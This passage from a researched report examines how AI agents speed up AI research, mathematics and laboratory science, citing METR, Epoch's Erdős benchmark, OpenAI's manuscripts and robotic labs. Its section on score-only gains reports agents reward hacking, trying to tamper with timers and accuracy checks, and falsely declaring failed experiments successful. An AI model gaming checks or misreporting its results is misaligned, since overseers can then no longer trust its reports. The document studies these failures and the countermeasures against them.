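| $200,000 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is just over $50,000. The laboratory does best by spending about $18,000 on the agent and the rest on people, switching when another dollar buys the same progress from either. With $100,000, the laboratory finds 71% of the improvements this way, compared with 63% using people alone.

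The model also explains why results depend on the code's history. An agent that starts from unoptimised code makes fast progress but stops short of the best human work. An agent that starts from code people have already optimised adds less but ends up with a better program. If another agent has already worked on the code, a new agent adds very little. This may have reduced the gains in METR's runs, because record 78 already included improvements made with AI.

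For the feedback loop, the model predicts that progress jumps with each new generation of agents and then returns to the human pace, whereas most of the growth models described so far predict a lasting speed-up. Cunningham and Shetty find that an acceleration can still sustain itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. If each doubling led to only 0.8 of another, there would be five doublings in total, including the first, before progress stopped.

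METR's results only partly support this account. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early, as the model predicts. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Their returns still diminished sharply, but they showed no firm ceiling. The model also leaves out AI's help to human researchers and the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents to find.

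Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that an agent's work on such problems in March 2026 was worth about a week of professional labour, and in another that it was worth about a month. METR's later figure for Opus 4.8 is 24 hours, which is lower than both estimates but comes from a single contest.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Agents are also likely to improve some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making trained models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as model design. They expect this difference to cause growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end when the parts that improved less begin to account for most of the resources used.

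In the earlier example, two necessary steps each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of ten, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, a reduction by a factor of about 1.8.

| Cost reduction in the improved step | Total cost | Overall gain | Extra gain from improving that step by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1-fold | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 0.55 | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
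| 100-fold | 0.505 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2-fold | 0% |

The last column is an elasticity, equal to the improved step's share of the remaining cost. By the end of the first tenfold gain, a feedback loop that runs through this step has therefore lost more than four fifths of its strength. Someone who measured the loop during that gain could conclude that it would sustain itself, and then see progress slow soon afterwards.

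The spurt ends even sooner if the improved step has little room to improve. If that step were a kernel already running at half of its maximum efficiency, the compute needed for the whole process could fall only to 0.75 of its original level, a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency.

Progress can restart if AI learns to improve the other step, which accounts for 91% of the cost after the tenfold gain in the first example. Doubling that step's efficiency would make the process another 1.8 times cheaper. How long AI research accelerates therefore depends on whether agents keep learning to improve whichever step costs the most, even when that step is expensive to test.

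### Gains that exist only in the score

An automatic score is also a weakness of the method, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, even if it isn't useful. Some versions score well by luck. Suppose the random error in timing a program has a standard deviation of 0.3%, and an agent writes 650 versions that are all as fast as the original. If it times each version once, the best will typically appear about 0.9% faster than the original. In METR's study, GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions, and its confirmed gain was about 1%.

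METR limited this problem by having agents repeat promising tests eight times and by timing every apparent improvement at least 40 times after the run. All the progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had recorded then disappeared.

Other changes improve the score without making the code more useful. One of GPT-5.5's changes stopped updating a large part of the network once training came very close to the target accuracy. This saved time in the contest but relied on knowing exactly where the target was. METR regards such changes as a special case of reward hacking, which is when an agent exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. The contest's maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but would have rejected these versions as too brittle.

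In early versions of the task, METR also saw agents try to cheat more directly, for example by interfering with the timer or the reported accuracy. METR then moved scoring, including the timer and the accuracy calculation, into files that the agents could not edit. It did not report how often agents made such attempts, but it did measure other kinds of false or unusable gains.

| Test | Result that did not hold up | Rate |
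|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, six models | All apparent progress was noise | 2 of 6 models |
| Speedrun, main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | The maintainer would reject the change | 3 of 10 changes |
| Speedrun, confirmed speed-up by Opus 4.8 | Came from changes the maintainer would reject | About 40% |
| Speedrun, confirmed speed-up by GPT-5.5 | Came from changes the maintainer would reject | About 50% |
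| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | Code passed the tests but maintainers would not accept it | About half |

The last row comes from a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*. These rates measure how far a good score overstates useful work. Reward hacking accounts for only part of that gap, because maintainers can also reject code for reasons unrelated to exploiting a test. If only acceptable changes count, the speed-up falls to about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

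Some problems allow a stricter check than testing. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents at Google DeepMind that work on quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, while a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. People still have to write or check the specification, and an agent could exploit a mistake in it.

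## Mathematics and open-ended research

Mathematics suits formal verification well because a theorem is already an exact statement and its proof needs no laboratory. An AI mathematician uses almost all its compute for inference, so the shortage of experiments that may slow AI research does not slow mathematics. Machine-learning research also happens on computers, but no program can reliably decide whether a paper's question is worthwhile or whether its results support its conclusion.

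### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. Each problem has a definite answer, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch uses for scoring, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

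The first and last figures are hard to compare exactly because in June 2026 Epoch fixed errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When an answer key is wrong, a correct solution scores nothing. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But a score of 97.6% requires solving almost all of the problems Epoch withheld, so most of the rise must be real.

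However, these problems all had known solutions, while research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved. Until recently, the evidence that AI could solve such problems came mostly from company announcements.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies usually announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested five models on the same open problems under the same rules.

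The problems come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's online catalogue listed 1,217 of them, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They vary greatly in importance, and many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom picked 68 whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard by August 2026.

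Each model got one attempt per problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It had no internet access and no human help, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, one solution costs about $10,000.

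Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Astra solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
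| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections of members have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2^n.

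Most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, at least two on each, and every one failed. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts this pattern, since a second run of the same agent has the same reach as the first. A newer AI model helped more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. That count includes anyone's solution, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not a benchmark score.

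### What a proof checker covers

A Lean proof contains a formal statement and a chain of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. To prevent cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the formal statements in advance, and their checker rejects a model's submission if it changes the statement, redefines a term in the statement or adds the desired conclusion as an axiom. Checking a proof this way takes no expert time.

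Whoever writes the proof bears the cost of formalising it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of money while formalising it, so the 3% may understate its mathematical ability.

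The kernel also does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems and resolved nine. One problem used the word "density", which has several technical meanings, without specifying which applied. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

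A correct Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and checking it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

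### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes solution came from an unreleased model that OpenAI began training only on 28 August. On 21 September, OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that this model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the claims within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI says it solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs, which are usually harder to check by computer without a language like Lean. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

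OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them, or one for every 11 attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom's figure of $10,000 is near the top of that range, though it includes formalisation.

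The Navier–Stokes solution may have cost far more. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on compute. OpenAI denies the allegations, as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* notes. If the allegations are true, neither the 88 hours nor the compute bill measures what the model could do without the mathematicians' data and ideas.

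### What mathematicians have confirmed

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others, bringing the total to 17, or about 2% of the manuscripts. That is a minimum, because experts can have read only a fraction of them closely in so short a time.

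Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports reactions to 700 AI mathematics papers that OpenAI published. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or correctable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about proofs that haven't been verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

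AGMAI, an unpaid group of nine mathematicians and physicists, advised OpenAI on the release. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Expert review of 722 manuscripts would take between about 1,400 and 2,200 separate reviews, with two or three referees on each manuscript. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, used that many per submission in its second round, when thirty referees judged 39 submissions. Formal checking removes part of this work, but not the work of making a proof useful to other mathematicians, who want to know why a result is true.

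OpenAI announced its next large claim on 26 October, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard model of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is half of another Millennium problem. This time OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private until five physicists it had chosen had examined it. In November they affirmed the result and released it with its Lean verification, but HeadTopics' *OpenAI's 'shepherds' affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that they do not claim to understand it fully. They had used Astra to help them read the code. The Lean check is stronger evidence than the physicists' review, because the physicists were not independent of OpenAI and relied partly on its model.

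Other claims have weaker support. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed technical difficulties from his work. But nobody had verified the proof by late November, and Kim doubts that anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. The same article reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, claimed in November to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. It says that researchers have verified this proof, but it cites a Russian newspaper for this and gives no details, so the claim needs better confirmation.

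### Research without an answer key

In machine-learning research, agents can often do the technical work and still produce a poor study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects and asked the projects' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question, though they also know best which mistakes are easy to make in answering it.

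Trehan and Chopra (2026) made four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper autonomously, using six agents that each handled one stage of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required the first author to be an AI system. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, drift from the plan when implementation got difficult, and lose track of earlier decisions. They also declared success when the experiment had clearly failed. An automatic proof checker would immediately catch a false claim of success in mathematics, but a hurried reader could miss one in a paper.

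Chan and colleagues cite a more successful system, The AI Scientist, later described in *Nature*, which generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. That paper was the only one of three submitted by the system's developers to pass, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do. The result shows that an agent can complete a modest paper, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent can do research that other people would build on.

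Agents do better on parts of AI research where results can be scored. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working autonomously found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. Anthropic compared agents it calls automated alignment researchers with 28 people. Such comparisons require someone to first choose the problem and decide how to measure success.

The time a task takes people only partly predicts whether an AI model can do it. Erdős's first problem had been open for 95 years when Astra settled it in 27 hours of work. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Tadepalli's estimate of how much research AI can automate assumes that a model can do every task below its time horizon and none above it. These cases contradict both parts of that assumption, so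 the estimate is less reliable for research than for the software tasks METR used to measure time horizons.

### Whether models lack research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good questions and promising experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of taste as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck in AI research.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas and generated others with a language model. They then had 79 researchers review both sets without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible, which suggests that models did not lack research taste.

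The advantage disappeared when people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas ended up scoring higher. A proposal can sound original because nobody has yet tested it and found that it doesn't work, so reviewers who see only proposals are poor judges of the author's research taste, whether the author is a person or a machine. Both studies used a 2024 model to generate ideas, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

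Models can also learn to predict experimental results, which is a different skill. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of thousands of published comparisons and asked it which of two research ideas would work better. In language processing, it chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A system like this could save experimental compute by discarding weak ideas early, but it needs a large record of similar experiments, which a new line of research lacks.

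Models can rank ideas of a familiar kind, and in Anthropic's tests of research judgement they increasingly found a better next step when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the claim that they lack taste is too broad. The evidence that they have taste is weaker for work where nobody has framed the question, and the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study and in Trehan and Chopra's occurred in work closer to that kind.

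Choosing questions matters in mathematics too. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Their benchmark cannot test how well a model chooses questions, because Erdős and others supplied them. OpenAI's October release might provide evidence, because several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself. They doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of these problems, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. If it also disclosed who or what had chosen each problem, mathematicians could compare the problems the model generated with those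 people gave it.

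## Laboratory science and physical engineering

More inference compute doesn't directly remove the physical limits on laboratory science. A computer can check a Lean proof as soon as someone has written it, but a biologist who wants to know whether a protein binds to its target has to make the protein and measure the binding. Cells take time to grow, laboratories share a limited number of instruments, and two runs of the same experiment rarely give the same number.

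### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose researchers spend 70 days of a 100-day project waiting for physical work and the other 30 reading, planning and analysing. If AI makes those 30 days ten times faster, the project takes 73 days, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take 70 days, so a far better model would add almost nothing. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

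The 70 days can shrink too. Suppose they consist of seven ten-day rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Physical work | Thinking | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | 30 days | 100 days | 1 |
| AI thinks ten times faster | 70 days | 3 days | 73 days | 1.4 |
| Four rounds instead of seven | 40 days | 3 days | 43 days | 2.3 |
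| Robots cut each round to five days | 20 days | 3 days | 23 days | 4.3 |
| Each round takes one day, the least the biology allows | 4 days | 3 days | 7 days | 14 |

A laboratory can finish in fewer rounds of testing if it chooses better experiments or tests several ideas in parallel. Parallel tests need more instruments and materials, and they don't help when the design of one test depends on the result of another. Robots shorten each round because they work at night and samples don't wait for staff.

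Faster thinking also helps more when the laboratory is fast. With four one-day rounds, the project would take 34 days with human thinking and seven with AI, which is almost five times faster. In the slow laboratory, the same AI made the project 1.4 times faster.

### Hypotheses from Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist develops hypotheses for people to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes agents built on Gemini that propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. The system can use more inference compute to refine the winners.

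In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), expert oncologists selected some of the proposals for testing, and laboratory experiments on cells confirmed the predictions. Because experts chose which proposals to test, we can't tell from the result how many of the original proposals would have failed. Google released the result as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the study 15 months later.

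Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to study liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. It picked out three regulators of gene activity and suggested existing drugs that act on them. Laboratory experiments supported these ideas too. The Stanford results appeared in December 2025, ten months after Google's preprint.

Google also tried the system on a question that a team had already answered, which was how certain viruses use the tails of other viruses. The team had not published the finding because of a pending patent. Horizons' *Large language models* reports that Co-Scientist received only the team's research question, introduction and list of references. That rules out copying the answer, but it is still a lot of help, because choosing a question and finding the relevant papers is part of the research. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, isn't surprised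 that AI can combine existing information into something new, but she calls the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

None of these results has reached patients. *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, on the same day. According to Nature Asia, the treatments Robin suggested still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### An enzyme search that took 21.5 hours

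Anthropic set up a molecular biology group with its own laboratory in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result that September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They used 215.6 million tokens and filed 19 reports for people to review.

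One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. An agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA sequences during a detour from its main task.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If that means three weeks to three months, the agents were roughly 20 to 100 times faster. The whole project took much longer than the search because people did all the laboratory work. They found that the cell's machinery copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. But by the time of the announcement, they had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

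The novelty of the discovery is disputed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and the partner gene. Days later, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen scientist said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude.

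The scientist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays his account from the New York Times, adds that the group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found on their own. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations.

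Outsiders can't check that reply. If it is accurate, the agents found in a day what specialists had found by hand but not published, which would be a large reduction in search time. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the 21.5 hours are weak evidence of how fast it can search unaided. His four years are not a fair comparison in either case, because his group was studying the enzymes as well as looking for them.

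### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let a language model choose experiments that robots carried out. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The recipe combines lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many cheaper ingredients whose effects depend on one another.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of about 78 mixtures, and software rejected designs the robots could not execute. The robots prepared the rest and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then used the measurements to plan the next round.

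| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to use |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the paper describing the previous record, better lysate and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new method of selecting designs |

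The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The project took six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) stresses that once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it needed only the last three rounds, which took two months, to beat the record.

People also contributed to the saving. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous recipe, and the standard protocol used 25% lysate instead of 30% and a little over half as much DNA. GPT-5 did not choose those amounts. Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and the DNA just before round 4, when the results jumped. The cheaper ingredients that GPT-5 did choose directly account for only about $34 of the $276 saved per gram. Its mixtures also saved money by producing more protein from the same lysate, but nobody ran the old and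 new mixtures with the same lysate to measure how much. The $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures.

The project ran into all three physical limits. Most plates had to incubate for 20 hours. When the laboratory was busy, some stayed in for up to 30 hours, and others spent six hours in a different machine because of instrument availability. These differences made the results harder to compare.

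Measurements were also noisy. Early on, GPT-5 noted that results for identical mixtures on one plate varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff traced this to solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and changing those solutions reduced the typical variation to 17%. The number of repeats needed for a given precision rises with the square of the variation, so at 40% the laboratory would have needed between five and six times as many repeats as at 17%. Even at 17%, with four repeats of each mixture, the difference between two mixtures has a standard error of about 12%, so one plate is not enough to reliably detect a 10% improvement.

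Incubation accounts for little of the six months. Six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the plates in each round had incubated together. The early rounds averaged about 40 days each and the later ones about 20. Smith and colleagues don't break this time down, but it included ordering new ingredients, preparing materials and repairing the process. Better-organised laboratories could therefore go much faster before biology limited them. They would also need more supplies, which already cost an automated laboratory more than its staff do.

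The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve of them, six were produced in large enough quantities to see with a standard laboratory method.

### Fewer tests or fewer rounds

GPT-5's success is weak evidence that the model picked experiments well. It relied on about 36,000 mixtures, counting every plate the laboratory ran, and costs also fell in the rounds when the team chose designs at random. In some rounds, a second language model graded the designs in the role of a senior scientist, but high grades did not clearly correlate with good results.

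Protein design offers better evidence of well-chosen tests. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help after the initial instructions. Many drugs work by binding to a target. More than 20% of the designs succeeded in laboratory tests, but the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports successes on 14 of the 15 targets. Most of the targets are standard and well studied, which probably helped.

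Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial site, reports a total of 354 successes from 1,320 designs, or 27%, and says that 10–15% is typical. The 10–15% figure needs better support. If it is right, a laboratory would have to test about 10 designs instead of 23 to have a 95% chance of at least one success on an average target.

That would save materials but hardly any time, because a laboratory can make and test 23 proteins in one batch. Choosing better designs shortens a project only when it removes a whole round of making and testing. For the target where every design failed, the next step is another round.

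### Novices at the bench

A laboratory without robots needs people who can do the work, and a language model might teach them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time.

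The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% (four people) with language models and 6.6% (five people) without. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Partial results slightly favour the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned only after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

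Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Videos show how to hold and move things, which is hard to convey in text. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* argues that models can draw on what scientists have written down but lack the tacit knowledge that comes from years of practice and failure, such as how to get a cell line to grow.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones may teach better. Novices may also gain less than trained biologists, who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

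### Claimed and confirmed materials

A robotic laboratory can make a material in days and still misidentify it. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made more than 40 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Language-processing models trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The system then identified the products from X-ray measurements.

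In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues examined every product of the A-Lab's 17 days of robotic work and concluded that none was new. The automatic analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable, and many products were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. Leeman's group posted its full critique about six weeks after the A-Lab's *Nature* paper appeared. The A-Lab did show that robots can follow recipes quickly, but its measurements needed expert interpretation, so faster synthesis alone moved the delay to that later step.

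### Drugs before and during trials

Even with better ideas, researchers can't skip the long stage of drug development in which they give the drug to patients and wait for results. Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is among the most advanced drugs for which AI helped to choose the target and design the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, relied mainly on specialised models rather than a general-purpose language model. The company took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, a stage that often takes several years.

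Human trials began around the end of 2021. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published encouraging results from a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. That was almost six years after work on the target began, and larger trials were still to come.

Suppose a conventional drug needs five years before trials and seven years in them. Cutting the first stage to a year and a half would shorten the total from 12 years to 8.5, a 1.4-fold speed-up, as in the example with 70% waiting. AI could save more time by picking drugs that are more likely to work, because most candidates fail in trials and each failure wastes years. Nobody can measure that benefit until many drugs picked this way have finished their trials.

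Language models already save time on clinical trial paperwork. Energy Daily, citing the Financial Times, reports that Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for preparing clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is less than 3% of a seven-year trial programme, though a company that writes several such reports one after another would save more.

### A circuit for Google's chips

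Chip designers can test much of their work on a computer before the chip is made, so a language model can get quick feedback. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported, among other examples, that the system had rewritten the description of a matrix multiplication circuit in Google's AI chips to remove unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google planned to include the change in an upcoming chip.

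DeepMind's technical paper also reports that the software which turns such descriptions into physical layouts had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Google did not publish how long the search took. Checking the logic on a computer confirms only that the circuit gives the right answers. Engineers can't confirm that a redesigned chip runs faster or uses less power until it has been manufactured and measured, which is part of why the chip-design loop takes years.

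## How gains differ between fields and how long they take to spread

Fields differ in how much AI can already do and how fast it is improving. In a field where AI performs poorly today, its performance may be catching up with its performance in software, keeping pace or falling further behind. The time horizon is the closest thing to a common scale, because programming tasks, mathematics problems and website forms can all be measured by how long they take a skilled person.

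### Time horizons by field

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted scores on existing benchmarks into time horizons. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had 50% horizons from about 50 minutes to more than three hours, and horizons doubled every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

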